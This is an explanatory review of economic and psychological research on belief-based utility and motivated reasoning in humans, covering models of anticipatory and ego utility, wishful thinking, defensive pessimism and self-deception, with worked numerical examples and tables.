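# Belief-based utility and motivated reasoning: do people gain utility from holding beliefs, and is that why they distort evidence?

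## What it means to value a belief, and what it means to distort evidence

Belief-based utility is the satisfaction or distress that people get directly from what they believe, apart from how the belief helps them decide what to do. A man who believes he is about to lose his job is miserable today, whether or not he loses it. Motivated reasoning means processing evidence in a way that favors a conclusion one wants to hold. Economists and psychologists have often combined the two ideas to explain human optimism. They argue that because some beliefs feel better than others, people trust evidence for the pleasant ones too readily and find fault with evidence for the rest.

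Not everyone accepts that people distort evidence because some beliefs are pleasant to hold. On a rival account, people do it to protect their self-image or group identity, or to persuade others, and how pleasant a belief is matters little. Sceptics of both accounts argue that much of the apparent distortion can be explained without any motive. If people distort evidence for comfort, doctors and regulators should expect disbelief whenever their news is frightening. If people do it for identity or persuasion, fright alone should not matter much, and disbelief should be concentrated on topics where the audience has a side to defend or a reputation to keep.

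### Beliefs as inputs to choice

Economists use "belief" narrowly, to mean the probability a person assigns to an outcome or a state of the world. Someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in computer science assigns probabilities to passing and to getting each kind of job afterwards, and has some idea of how much she would like each job. In the standard theory, she multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and enrols if the total is higher than for any alternative. Her beliefs serve only as weights in this theory, and she gets no utility from holding them.

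In *Thoughts and Players*, a 2022 chapter on how economists treat beliefs, Molnar and Loewenstein trace this view to two mid-century theorists. Leonard Savage allowed the weights to be personal judgements rather than known odds. George Stigler assumed that information is valuable only to the extent that it improves decisions.

The standard decision maker wants her beliefs to be as accurate as possible, because accurate beliefs lead to better choices. She never refuses free information, since she can ignore it if it turns out to be useless. Its value to her can therefore be zero but never negative, as Bénabou and Tirole (2016) point out in *Mindful Economics*. She also has no reason to lean towards optimism. Her evidence may be thin and her estimates wrong, but the estimates should be too low about as often as too high.

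A belief's instrumental value is the benefit it brings through actions, whether the believer's own or other people's. For example, an employer may hire a candidate because he plainly believes in himself. More accurate beliefs are more useful in the textbook case, where only the believer's own actions matter, but an inaccurate belief can be more useful than an accurate one when other people's reactions also matter.

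### Utility from the belief itself

Belief-based utility means that a person's utility depends on their beliefs as well as on outcomes such as income or health. In the lecture slides *Belief-Based Utility*, Rabin (2018) writes standard utility as U(c), where c stands for outcomes, and belief-based utility as U(c, p), where p stands for the person's current beliefs. Expected utility already includes probabilities, but uses them only to weight outcomes, whereas p in U(c, p) describes a state of mind that is itself pleasant or unpleasant.

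Two kinds of belief-based utility come up often. Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or dread people feel now about the future they expect for themselves, as when they look forward to a wedding or lie awake before an operation. Ego utility is the pleasure or pain people get from their beliefs about their own abilities or character. Rabin also lists envy, grief, jealousy and the suspense of not yet knowing a match's score, and he thinks most preferences depend on beliefs in this way.

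Such preferences change behaviour even in someone whose beliefs are accurate. In one of Rabin's examples, a traveller considers a $10,000 holiday package that she must buy months ahead. The trip, the memories and the months of anticipation are together well worth the price, but the trip and the memories alone are not. Suppose she can cancel until the day before and get back all but $50. By then the anticipation is over, so she will cancel. Because she knows this in advance, she cannot look forward to going, and she does not buy. If the seller allows no refunds, she buys, goes, and is better off, whereas in ordinary decision theory nobody gains by losing an option. She would do better still if she could buy the refundable package and believe that she will go, but a fully rational person, as Rabin defines one, correctly predicts her own conduct and so cannot hold that belief.

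These ideas have a long history. When Jeremy Bentham listed the sources of pleasure and pain in 1789, most were mental, such as reputation, memory, imagination, expectation and relief. Adam Smith thought that people toiled largely to win the notice and approval of others. By Molnar and Loewenstein's account, economists treated beliefs as a source of utility until the middle of the twentieth century, then stopped because beliefs, unlike food and housing, have no measurable quantities or prices. Economists later returned to the idea. In 1982 George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled workers in a hazardous industry who choose to believe accidents are unlikely because constant fear is unpleasant, and who therefore skip precautions. Thomas Schelling's essay *The Mind as a Consuming Organ* (1987) extended the notion of consumption to memories, hopes and the respect of colleagues, on the grounds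 that "we also consume by thinking." In psychology, critics had argued during the 1970s that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could have a purely cognitive explanation. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, answered them by asking how motives enter into reasoning.

### What counts as distorting evidence

To call a belief distorted, researchers need to know what the undistorted belief would have been. They mostly calculate this Bayesian benchmark with Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief according to how much likelier the new evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

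Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that she scored in the top half of her class. She then gets a message saying which half she is in, and such messages are right two times in three. Among 600 students like her, 300 would be in each half. Of the top 300, 200 would be told correctly that they are in the top half. Of the bottom 300, 100 would be told the same thing by mistake. So 200 of the 300 students who get good news are in the top half, and a student who gets it should raise her estimate to 67%. By the same reasoning, bad news should lower her estimate to 33%. If she gets one message of each kind, she should return to 50%.

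The cancelling is easier to see in odds. She starts at 1 to 1, and good news doubles the odds while bad news halves them. On a logarithmic scale, doubling and halving are steps of equal length in opposite directions, and the length of the step is the weight she gives the message. Asymmetric updating means giving good news a different weight from equally informative bad news. Suppose she takes the full step up for good news but only half the step down for bad. Bad news then divides her odds by about 1.4 (the square root of 2) instead of 2. After one message of each kind, her odds are about 1.4 to 1, a probability of about 59% instead of 50%. The error compounds with more messages, and after ten good and ten bad ones, which together carry no information, her odds are 32 to 1.

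| Messages heard | Bayesian benchmark | Bad news at half weight | All news at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good | 67% | 67% | 59% |
| One bad | 33% | 41% | 41% |
| One good, one bad | 50% | 59% | 50% |
| Ten good, ten bad | 50% | 97% | 50% |

The right-hand column shows conservatism, a general reluctance to change one's belief in either direction. After a single piece of bad news, a conservative student and an asymmetric one are both at 41%, so an experimenter must also measure how people respond to good news to tell them apart. The two habits can also occur together, and *Managing Self-Confidence*, a series of experiments on how people judge their own abilities, found both.

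The benchmark starts from whatever the person believed beforehand, so it cannot show whether that earlier belief was itself distorted. A student who was 80% sure of being in the top half, and who then hears bad news, should still be 67% sure. An onlooker may think she ignored the news, but she has followed Bayes' rule exactly, however she arrived at the 80%. Kunda recounts that the critics of the 1970s argued much the same thing, that people may draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions are more plausible given what they already believed.

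Motivated reasoning is one explanation for the pattern of asymmetric updating. It requires a motive, meaning anything that makes one conclusion more attractive to hold than another, such as comfort, self-image, identity, persuasion, or an excuse for something one would like to do. Wishful thinking is the special case in which the aim is to feel better about the future. Rigoli's *Bayes or Pascal?* models the motive by including value in Bayesian inference, so that forming a belief resembles making an unconscious decision.

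Bénabou and Tirole suggest distinguishing motivated errors from mechanical ones by checking whether their direction fits the person's goals. If someone insecure about his looks merely tended to confirm what he already thought, he would take an ambiguous remark as an insult. They argue that most people find a kinder reading. The test is sensible, but it depends on the researcher correctly guessing what the person wants to believe.

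People with a motive to reach a conclusion still can't believe whatever they please. Kunda distinguishes the goal of being accurate, which leads people to reason in the ways they consider most appropriate, from directional goals, which lead them to reason in the ways most likely to produce a particular answer. Even with a directional goal, people want a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. A student who hopes to succeed academically may recall her past successes more readily than her failures, work out a theory of why her temperament suits study, and sincerely feel that she has weighed the matter. If she can't build such a case, she has to give up the conclusion. The cost of distortion is what a person loses by moving a belief away from the evidence, through worse decisions or mental strain. The model in *Wishful Thinking*, for instance, penalizes beliefs that lie too far from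 those of an objective observer.

### Four combinations

Whether a belief directly pleases or pains its holder is a separate question from whether the holder distorts the evidence for it. Both can be true of a belief, or only one, or neither.

In Akerlof and Dickens's model, workers gain utility from believing that their factory is safe, because fear is unpleasant. They therefore distort the evidence to persuade themselves that it is safe, and have more accidents as a result.

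A patient waiting for a biopsy result may lie awake over a 10% chance of cancer and still put the chance at 10%. She cares a great deal about this belief but has not distorted it. Rabin gives a numerical example of the same thing. Henrik's utility is u = w − e + φ√p, where w is his income, e is the cost of his effort, p is the probability he assigns to being good at making widgets, and φ measures how much he cares about being good at it. He would rather believe 80% than 70%, but he follows Bayes' rule, so he can only choose whether to look for evidence. Suppose the available evidence would move him from 70% to either 80% or 60%, with equal chances. The square roots of 0.8 and 0.6 average 0.835, while the square root of 0.7 is 0.837, so he prefers not to see the evidence.

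If Henrik's utility is p instead of √p, his reluctance disappears, because 0.8 and 0.6 average exactly 0.7. He now seeks information exactly when a standard decision maker would, however much he cares about his talent. Belief-based utility can therefore matter a lot to a person's happiness without affecting his inferences or how much information he seeks.

Refusing information is also different from misreading it. Bénabou and Tirole count both as strategies of self-deception, and their example of refusal is people at risk of Huntington's disease who turn down a free and accurate test. Such a person may still judge her risk correctly, in which case she has avoided new evidence without distorting the evidence she already has.

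People can also distort evidence without getting any direct pleasure from the resulting belief, though this case is less familiar. An entrepreneur may become overconfident because confident people raise more money, even if he doesn't enjoy his confidence. Bénabou and Tirole also describe athletes who attribute past victories to luck in order to make themselves train harder. This is hard to explain with any theory based on comfort, because the athletes bend the evidence toward the less flattering conclusion. Simple error also belongs in this category, since a juror who misunderstands a statistic may end up far from the Bayesian benchmark without any motive.

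Sometimes a person neither values a belief for its own sake nor distorts the evidence. For example, a bookmaker with no attachment to either club in a match wants to set accurate odds because she loses money if they are wrong.

### Where the vocabulary overlaps

Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, relies on this separation. He argues that people may be happier for hearing good news and still weigh it fairly, and that the beliefs they find most attractive to hold need not be the ones that make them happiest. He concludes that belief-based utility is not enough to make people distort their inferences. Both the title and this conclusion need careful reading, because ego utility is itself a kind of belief-based utility. Researchers regularly present self-image as a rival to the pleasant-belief explanation, but a man who overrates his intelligence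 because it feels good to be clever is distorting evidence for the sake of a pleasant belief.

Researchers classify the motives for holding a belief differently. Bénabou and Tirole group ego utility and anticipatory utility together as affective motives, which they distinguish from functional ones, such as keeping oneself at a hard task or convincing other people. Thaler distinguishes valence, which is whether a piece of news is pleasant or unpleasant to believe, from a group of functional motives that includes self-image. One could therefore accept Thaler's conclusion about pleasant news that has no bearing on the self and still think that ego utility distorts inference a good deal. *Why and When Beliefs Change* uses "utility" more broadly than Thaler or Bénabou and Tirole do, for every outcome of holding a belief, from good feelings to material gain.

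Part of the dispute is about which beliefs people have a motive to hold. News differs in valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and in ego relevance (how much it bears on the receiver's self-image). A rise in the survival rate of children with leukaemia is pleasant news with little ego relevance for most people, while a high score on one's own intelligence test is pleasant and has a great deal. Political identity can also make unpleasant news welcome. In Thaler's example, a high murder rate under Barack Obama is bad news for anyone, but for a Republican it is also evidence that the other side's policies failed.

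## The view that people enjoy or suffer their beliefs directly

On the simplest account of motivated reasoning, the comfort a belief brings is enough to make people favour it. People spend much of their lives waiting for things to happen, and the wait is more pleasant if they expect it to end well, so they lean towards expecting that. The account claims that feelings about the future can change what people choose even when everyone's beliefs are accurate, and that these feelings also change the beliefs, as they do for the factory workers in Akerlof and Dickens's 1982 model.

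### Savouring and dread

In the standard theory of choice over time, people discount the future, so they want pleasant things soon and unpleasant things late. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, pointed out that people often do the reverse, such as storing an expensive bottle of champagne for years or bringing a dental appointment forward. He attributed this to savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to something, and dread, the pain of expecting something bad.

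He asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to obtain or avoid each of five outcomes, either immediately or after delays of up to ten years, and told them to treat every outcome as certain. Their answers about gaining or losing money fitted the standard theory, since sums mattered less the further off they were, but their other answers did not. On average, they would pay more for a kiss from a film star of their choice in three days than for one immediately. They would pay slightly more to avoid a 110-volt shock in three days than an immediate one, and a good deal more to avoid one a year or ten years away.

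Loewenstein's model adds the savouring before an event to the pleasure of the event itself. Let L be how long the event lasts, r the ordinary discount rate, v how vividly a person can imagine the event, and k how quickly savouring weakens as the event gets more distant. Postponing a pleasant event is worthwhile when

(v/k)(1 − e^(−kL)) > 1 − e^(−rL).

The left side is the extra savouring that a short delay brings, and the right side is the loss from having the event later. For a very brief event the condition reduces to v > r, and for a very long one to v > k. Loewenstein assumes that k is larger than r, because people save for retirement long before they start to daydream about it. An event with v between r and k is therefore worth postponing if it is very brief but not if it is very long. The same reasoning applies to unpleasant events. People want to get a short, vivid shock over with,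 but they would put off losing a leg as long as they could.

Hypothetical answers from 30 students are weak evidence, but later studies used real events. Molnar and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which some people chose to get a stronger electric shock immediately rather than wait for a weaker one. *Waiting for Merlot* (2014) covers purchases people were actually planning, and includes a large study that sampled people's experiences in daily life. People got value from looking forward to their purchases, and more from looking forward to experiences than to possessions.

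Loewenstein considered outcomes that were certain, but most of what people hope for or fear may not happen. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory to the feelings people have before they learn the outcome, such as hope, anxiety and suspense. In their theory, people have preferences about these feelings as well as about the outcome itself. A person's ranking of her options can then change merely because time has passed. For example, a traveller may want to cancel her holiday once the months of looking forward to it are over. Caplin and Leahy also applied the theory to investment. If owning shares means months of worry, investors will want compensation for the worry as well as the risk, which may partly explain why shares have historically paid so much more than safe bonds.

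People in both models judge probabilities correctly, and the students dreaded a shock they knew was coming. This work is good evidence that beliefs matter to the people who hold them, but it does not show whether people distort evidence as a result.

### Why a little optimism pays

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) let feelings change beliefs as well. They asked which beliefs would make a person happiest on average over her life. In their model, her happiness at any moment includes remembered, present, and expected pleasures. She starts with the beliefs that maximize the average, then updates them by Bayes' rule and acts on them. The average uses the true probabilities, since these determine what happens to her. She has to live with the decisions her beliefs lead to, so she can't enjoy expecting to be rich tomorrow while saving as if she expected to be poor.

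She also can't believe in something impossible. She may be convinced that she will win the lottery, for example, but only if she has a ticket.

A small bias towards optimism usually raises an investor's average happiness, as the following example shows. Suppose she can stake part of her wealth on a venture that will either double the stake or lose it, and the true chance of success is 60%. If her utility is the logarithm of her final wealth and she believes the chance of success is q, she will stake a fraction 2q − 1 of her wealth. With an accurate belief, she stakes 20%. The table shows her gains and losses as she becomes more confident, in thousandths of a unit of utility.

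| Believed chance of success | Share of wealth staked | Gain in anticipatory utility | Loss from the worse decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 61% | 22% | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| 65% | 30% | 25.6 | 5.4 |
| 70% | 40% | 62.1 | 22.6 |
| 82% | 64% | 201.6 | 132.0 |
| 90% | 80% | 347.9 | 311.2 |

For small distortions, the gain is first-order, meaning that it is roughly proportional to the distortion, while the loss is second-order, meaning that it grows with the square of the distortion. She already has money in the venture, so each extra point of confidence lets her look forward a little more to winning. The loss starts small because her best stake is 20%, and a stake close to that does little harm. Going from 61% to 70% makes the distortion ten times as large, the gain about 15 times as large and the loss more than 100 times as large.

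Brunnermeier and Parker give equal weight to the period of looking forward and the period of consuming the result. On that basis, the investor should raise her confidence until she puts the chance at about 82%, which is a large error. Her true expected utility is then lower than if she had never invested, so the harm from bad decisions is a rather weak check on optimism when anticipation counts for this much. Brunnermeier and Parker allow that other things may also stop people from moving their beliefs far from reality, and that one could add a penalty for doing so.

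People in their model are optimistic about their own prospects, but not necessarily about the world. In one example, a risky asset has a 75% chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of investors overrate its chances and buy it, while the other 22% put its chances at only 38% and bet against it. Both groups are optimistic about their own bets. The model also implies that people like long shots such as lottery tickets, which lose money on average but let the buyer dream about a large prize for a small stake.

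### A mental cost of distortion

Caplin and Leahy's *Wishful Thinking* objects that the investor in this model must use the true probabilities when her beliefs are set and the distorted ones when she acts, as if she were two people. This is awkward, particularly if beliefs can change repeatedly. Caplin and Leahy drop the true probabilities from her calculation and rely instead on their penalty for straying from an objective observer's beliefs.

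When there are two possible outcomes, the person in the model multiplies the objective odds of the better one by e^(θg), where g is how much better it is and θ is how easily she can shift her beliefs. If θg is 2, the odds become about 7.4 times as high. An even chance becomes 88%, a 1% chance becomes only 7%, and a zero chance stays at zero. Wishful thinking can therefore shift beliefs most when the outcome is uncertain, as with planning for retirement or valuing a house unlike any other.

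Caplin and Leahy use this to explain procrastination. Suppose a job takes 1 unit of effort today. Tomorrow it will take half a unit if the worker is free, but if he is busy he will have to leave it until later, when it will take 2 units. The two are equally likely, so the job will take 1.25 units on average if he waits, and he should do it today. With θ equal to 1, however, he believes his chance of being free is better than four in five. He therefore expects the job to take only 0.77 units if he waits, so he puts it off.

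In a second version, people distort how they read new evidence and then apply Bayes' rule correctly to the distorted reading. Their reasoning looks faultless to them, but an experimenter who knows how reliable the evidence was will still find that they gave it the wrong weight.

*Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2022) applies this view to public health and finance. A person who skips a preventive treatment does best if the illness turns out to be mild, so a wishful thinker overestimates the chance that it will be. Information campaigns that promote the treatment should therefore work less well on her than on a Bayesian, but a broker selling a risky product should find her easier to persuade.

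### The formula used in experiments

Experimenters mostly use a simpler version. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, developed it for people threatened with electric shocks, and Drobner and Goerg (2024), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, adapted it to beliefs about one's own score on an intelligence test. Let p be the belief that Bayes' rule recommends and b the belief a person ends up with. Her utility is

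U = a·b + ½(1 + 2bp − b²)M − c(p − b)².

The first term is belief-based utility, where *a* is how pleasant the belief is. The last term is the mental effort of distortion, where *c* is how hard it is to move a belief away from the evidence.

The middle term comes from the way experimenters pay people for honest answers. Suppose a woman states a probability b that she scored in the top half on a test. A computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below b, she wins a prize M provided she scored in the top half. If it is above b, she enters a lottery that pays M with a probability equal to the number. The first case adds bp to her chance of winning and the second adds (1 − b²)/2, for a total of ½(1 + 2bp − b²). Her chance of winning is highest when b equals p, so the payment gives her a reason to be accurate.

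To find the belief that maximizes U, differentiate with respect to b and set the result to zero:

a + M(p − b) + 2c(p − b) = 0, and so b = p + a/(M + 2c).

Suppose the evidence supports an even chance, so p = 0.5, and let a = 0.2 and c = 1. With M = 2, the distortion is 0.2/4 = 0.05, so she puts the chance at 55%. The extra five points give her 0.01 in pleasure but lose her 0.0025 in expected winnings and another 0.0025 in mental cost. With M = 20, the distortion is 0.2/22, so she puts the chance at about 50.9%. Five points of optimism would now cost her 0.025 in expected winnings alone, which is more than the 0.01 she would gain in pleasure.

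The formula makes three predictions. First, distortion should grow with the pleasure of the belief. Doubling a to 0.4 takes her from 55% to 60% when M is 2. In Engelmann and colleagues' shock experiments, a is how much people mind the wait, multiplied by the chance and the painfulness of a shock, so worse threats should also produce more distortion. Second, distortion should shrink as the reward for accuracy rises. Third, it should be larger when the evidence is ambiguous, because Engelmann and colleagues assume that unclear evidence is easier to bend and so lowers c. Cutting c to 0.25 takes her from 55% to 58% when M is 2, but makes almost no difference when M is 20. Tests of the prediction about rewards have had mixed results. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, larger rewards reduced wishful thinking only on a task where extra effort could make the evidence clearer.

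An experimenter can infer only the ratio of *a* to *M* + 2*c* from the size of a distortion. Finding no distortion therefore doesn't show that the belief had no value to the person, because the evidence may have been too clear to distort. Finding one doesn't identify the kind of pleasure involved either, since Drobner and Goerg let *a* cover both ego utility and anticipatory utility.

The formula also does not specify where p comes from, which matters in experiments on asymmetric updating. Suppose the woman has already inflated her belief from 50% to 55%, and then hears bad news that is right two times in three. If p is updated from the original 50%, it falls to 33%, and she ends at 38%. Bayes' rule would also take someone from 55% to 38%, so she seems to respond to the news almost perfectly. If p is updated from her inflated 55%, she ends at 43%, and an experimenter would find that she had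 underweighted the bad news. The same taste for good news can therefore produce either a steady overestimate or a new error with every message.

### Do people want the belief or the fact?

A father worried about his daughter's safety would probably refuse a pill that made him certain she was safe. This suggests that he cares about her safety and hardly at all about his own state of mind. People who seem to value pleasant beliefs may value only the facts those beliefs are about.

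Loewenstein's survey bears on this objection because the kiss stayed the same while the wait for it changed. He also chose a film star's kiss to rule out other reasons for delay. Such a kiss is no scarcer today than in three days, and while a student might use a little time to prepare for it, three days would hardly help more than one. The people who took a stronger shock to avoid waiting are even better evidence, because they accepted a worse outcome to shorten their dread.

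The belief-choice model doesn't require people to care more about beliefs than facts. The full version that Engelmann and colleagues use also includes a term for the pain of the shock itself. That term depends on the true chance of a shock, which a person's beliefs can't change, so it drops out when one solves for b. The father may care far more about his daughter than about his peace of mind. As long as he cares somewhat about his peace of mind, and nothing he does will affect her safety, he still has a reason to be optimistic. He may refuse the pill because, once certain she was safe, he would stop checking on her and so make worse decisions. He may also value the truth for its own sake, in which case his c is high.

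Molnar and Loewenstein suggest why people might have come to care about both their beliefs and the facts. Someone who enjoys believing that others think well of her will try to earn their good opinion, which helps her to survive and have children. The pleasure comes from the belief, but it normally leads her to improve what others actually think of her. But she could get the same pleasure by changing only her belief, which can be much less work. On this account, there must be limits on what people can believe, or the pleasure would stop being useful.

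### Can anyone believe something because it is comforting?

A theory in which people choose their beliefs to maximize their utility seems to describe something nobody can do. To believe something is to take it to be true. If a man realizes that he thinks his marriage is sound only because he couldn't bear the alternative, he sees that his reason for believing it has nothing to do with whether it is true. One would then expect him to stop believing it, or merely to hope that it is true.

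The objection is about what people can believe, which is a separate question from what they should believe. Philosophers disagree about the second question. W. K. Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence, while Blaise Pascal and William James thought that practical benefits could justify belief in God (reviewed in Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020, *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*). On the first question, Cusimano and Lombrozo report that cognitive scientists mostly agree that beliefs are not under voluntary control, although Americans without that training tend to think they are.

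Brunnermeier and Parker reply that nobody in their model consciously chooses their beliefs. They treat the process that turns true probabilities into believed ones as "hard-wired and subconscious", and assume that people are unaware their beliefs may be biased. In the version they find plausible, people approach a task with too much optimism and then think harder about it when more is at stake. For example, an academic assumes a paper will be easy to write, and questions this only when someone asks her to present it next week.

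*Wishful Thinking* replies that experience rarely settles a question, so people can choose among the beliefs that the evidence allows. A homeowner who has heard five forecasts of house prices may believe the most optimistic one. This kind of choice is easier to make knowingly, because she can admit that she likes the forecast and still point out that experts are often wrong.

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, challenge the assumption that people give up a biased belief once they notice the bias. They asked 347 adults whether they believed various propositions, such as that God exists or that immigration helps the American economy, and which way their evidence pointed. Participants also rated the moral value of believing each one, for example whether it would make them more helpful to society, and its practical value, such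 as whether it would make their lives easier. When people thought their evidence did not favour a proposition, they still believed it 17% of the time. In the fifth of cases where they saw the most moral value in believing, they did so 43% of the time, and they generally felt justified.

Those figures are correlations, so believers may credit a belief with moral benefits because they already hold it. In a further experiment, people received one of two very similar studies of restaurant tipping, one of which had found that ethnic minorities tipped less than white customers, while the other had found no difference. In this experiment and two others, people whose moral concerns had biased their judgement tended to recognize the bias and approve of it.

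This supports the comfort view less than it might seem. Once Cusimano and Lombrozo accounted for moral value, practical value did not help explain what people believed beyond their evidence. People admit to thinking well of a friend out of loyalty, but few admit to thinking well of their own prospects because it comforts them. If comfort does distort beliefs, it seems to do so mainly when people don't notice, so asking them is a poor way to find out. Experimenters have to vary how pleasant a conclusion is and see whether beliefs change.

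### Would people who fear disappointment prefer pessimism?

Hoping for a good result makes the wait more pleasant and a bad result more painful. A candidate who was sure of getting a job takes the rejection harder than one who never expected it. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (2009), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin model people who gain or lose utility when their expectations change. Bad news hurts these people more than equally good news pleases them, so they could have a reason to keep their hopes down, a habit psychologists call defensive pessimism.

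A small addition to the belief-choice formula shows what is at stake. Suppose a bad outcome hurts by an extra d·b, so that it hurts more the more confident the person was of a good one. A bad outcome happens with probability 1 − p, so her expected disappointment is d·b(1 − p), and her best belief becomes

b = p + [a − d(1 − p)]/(M + 2c).

In the earlier example with M = 2, suppose d is 0.6. If her true chance is 50%, the fear of disappointment outweighs the pleasure of hoping, and she believes it is 47.5% instead of 55%. If her true chance is 90%, disappointment is unlikely, and she is slightly optimistic again, believing it is 93.5%.

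She enjoys her hopes for as long as she waits, but is disappointed only when she learns the result. If a longer wait doubles a to 0.4, she is optimistic even when her true chance is 50%, and believes it is 52.5%. She should therefore be most hopeful when the result is a long way off and most guarded just before it arrives. If she will never learn the result, she has no disappointment to fear.

Defenders of the comfort view mostly accept the point. Engelmann and colleagues consider an extension in which a shock hurts less if one expected it. They treat the two motives as opposing forces, so if people in an experiment are optimistic on balance, hope was the stronger motive. *Wishful Thinking* also grants that fear of disappointment may lead some people to choose pessimistic beliefs, and claims only that wishful thinking is an important part of how beliefs form.

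If hope explains every optimistic error and fear of disappointment explains every pessimistic one, no error in either direction could count against the theory. To test it, a researcher has to predict which feeling will be stronger, for instance after changing the length of the wait or the size of the threat, and then check whether beliefs shift as the formula implies.

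## The view that distortion protects self-image, identity or standing

People may prefer a gloomy belief to a hopeful one because they fear disappointment, but they may also have reasons that have little to do with how the belief feels. A student may tell herself that an exam will be hard so that she will study for it. A landlord who wants to evict a tenant may decide that the tenant is a cheat. On the rival account of motivated reasoning, people distort evidence to reach beliefs that let them like themselves, keep them working, excuse what they want to do, or help them win other people over.

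The best argument for this account is that human bias is uneven. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) consider the idea that evolution simply made people overweight good news about themselves. They object that overconfidence varies a great deal between tasks and over time, that many people underrate themselves, and that people work hard to explain away criticism. These patterns make more sense if people distort their beliefs only when doing so benefits them.

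### Liking oneself

*Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice* (Kőszegi, 2006) models someone who enjoys thinking well of herself but always follows Bayes' rule. In one example, she could work in a record shop or open her own. Her ego utility is 1 if she believes she is good enough to do better as an owner, and 0 otherwise. Before she decides, she can gather free evidence about her business skill and stop whenever she likes.

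Someone choosing a career has good reason to look for more evidence about herself if the evidence so far is discouraging, since more of it might raise her opinion of herself and will help her choose. She may stop looking if the evidence is encouraging, to avoid finding something that lowers that opinion.

Suppose 54 people do this, half of them have the skill, and each message is right two times in three. Each person stops as soon as she thinks she probably has the skill, or after three messages. Of the 27 who have it, 18 get a good first message and stop, and another 4 get a bad message followed by two good ones. Of the 27 who lack it, 9 get a good first message and stop, and another 2 get a bad message followed by two good ones. So 33 people, or 61%, conclude that they probably have the skill, though only half do. With no limit on the number of messages, the figure would be 75%.

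Ego utility has changed how much evidence these people gather, but not how they interpret it. The 33 optimists each put their chance of having the skill at 67%, and 22 of them (67%) do have it. The average belief across all 54 people is still 50%. Researchers would therefore find overconfidence if they asked people whether they had the skill, but not if they asked for probabilities.

Protecting their self-image also affects what people do next. The woman may stay an employee even though she expects to earn more as an owner, because running a shop would test her good opinion of herself by revealing her skill, which working in one would not do. In Kőszegi's model, the more people care about their self-image, the more of them believe they could succeed, but hardly any try once they care enough. Someone who tries and does badly may carry on at an expected loss, hoping that a good year will restore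 her good opinion of herself.

### Staying motivated

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people have a reason to be confident even if confidence gives them no pleasure. The model starts from the fact that people give too much weight to the present. A clerk may sincerely plan to study for a professional exam next month, then put it off when the time comes.

Let V be the value of passing, c the effort of studying, and θ her chance of passing if she studies. If we ignore ordinary discounting, she wants her future self to study whenever θV is greater than c. When the time comes, the effort is immediate but the benefit is still months away, so she multiplies the benefit by β, a number less than 1. She then studies only if βθV is greater than c. If her chance of passing lies between c/V and c/(βV), she won't study, even though she had earlier wanted herself to.

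Suppose V is 100, c is 30 and β is 0.6. In advance, she wants to study if her chance is above 30%, but when the time comes she will study only if she thinks it is above 50%. She doesn't know how able she is, so her chance could be 24%, 45% or 90%, all equally likely. The average is 53%, so as things stand she will study. She could find out her actual chance by taking a free aptitude test.

| True chance of passing | Net value of studying | Without the test | With the test |
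|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | −6 | Studies | Gives up |
| 45% | 15 | Studies | Gives up |
| 90% | 60 | Studies | Studies |
| Average gain | | 23 | 20 |

The test would save her from a hopeless attempt if her chance is 24%, but it would also put her off a worthwhile one if her chance is 45%. On balance, she is better off not taking it, but only because she can't trust herself to carry out her plans. If she had no problem with temptation (β = 1), she would study at 45% as well, and the test would raise her average gain to 25.

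Someone less confident has reason to take the test. If her best possible chance were 60% instead of 90%, her average chance would be 43%, and she would not study without the test. Taking it could then only help, because she might learn that her chance is 60%. Bénabou and Tirole prove that if one person would refuse such information to protect her motivation, anyone who started out more confident would too, because they have more to lose.

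They explain self-handicapping in the same way. In some experiments, people with fragile self-confidence chose to take a performance-impairing drug just before an intelligence test. They would learn nothing about their ability from failing under the drug.

### Forgetting bad news

People can't avoid all bad news, so Bénabou and Tirole also assume that they can influence what they remember. Someone can reread a letter of praise, throw away a harsh review, or look for reasons to discredit the reviewer. But she knows she does this, so she can't fully trust her happy memories.

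Suppose that 60 people out of 100 get discouraging feedback about a career and have a 30% chance of succeeding in it. The other 40 get none and have an 80% chance, so the average chance is 50%. If two thirds of the discouraged people forget the feedback, 80 people remember nothing bad. They realize that half of the people in their position must have forgotten something, so they each put their chance at 55%. Four people in five now think they are better than average, even though they have all followed Bayes' rule. The 40 who forgot their feedback overestimate their chance by 25 percentage points, and the 40 who never got any underestimate theirs by the same amount.

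In the model, the talented people are the modest ones, because they may have forgotten bad news and so can't be sure that they really did well. Hiding bad news from oneself and facing it can both become self-sustaining habits. If a person usually hides bad news from herself, she learns little from remembering none, so hiding one more piece is unlikely to make her recklessly confident. If she is usually honest with herself, remembering no bad news is convincing evidence that she did well, so hiding some would be dangerous. She may end up in the habit of hiding bad news even when honesty would serve her better. Self-deception tends to help when tasks are very hard and willpower is weak, and to do harm when tasks are only moderately hard.

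Some evidence suggests that memory works roughly like this. In their 2016 survey, Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which Chew and colleagues showed people questions from an intelligence test they had taken two months earlier. Remembering a wrong answer as right was six times as likely as the opposite mistake. But 56% recalled giving correct answers to questions they had never seen. This cannot happen in the 2002 model, where people can lose memories but not invent them.

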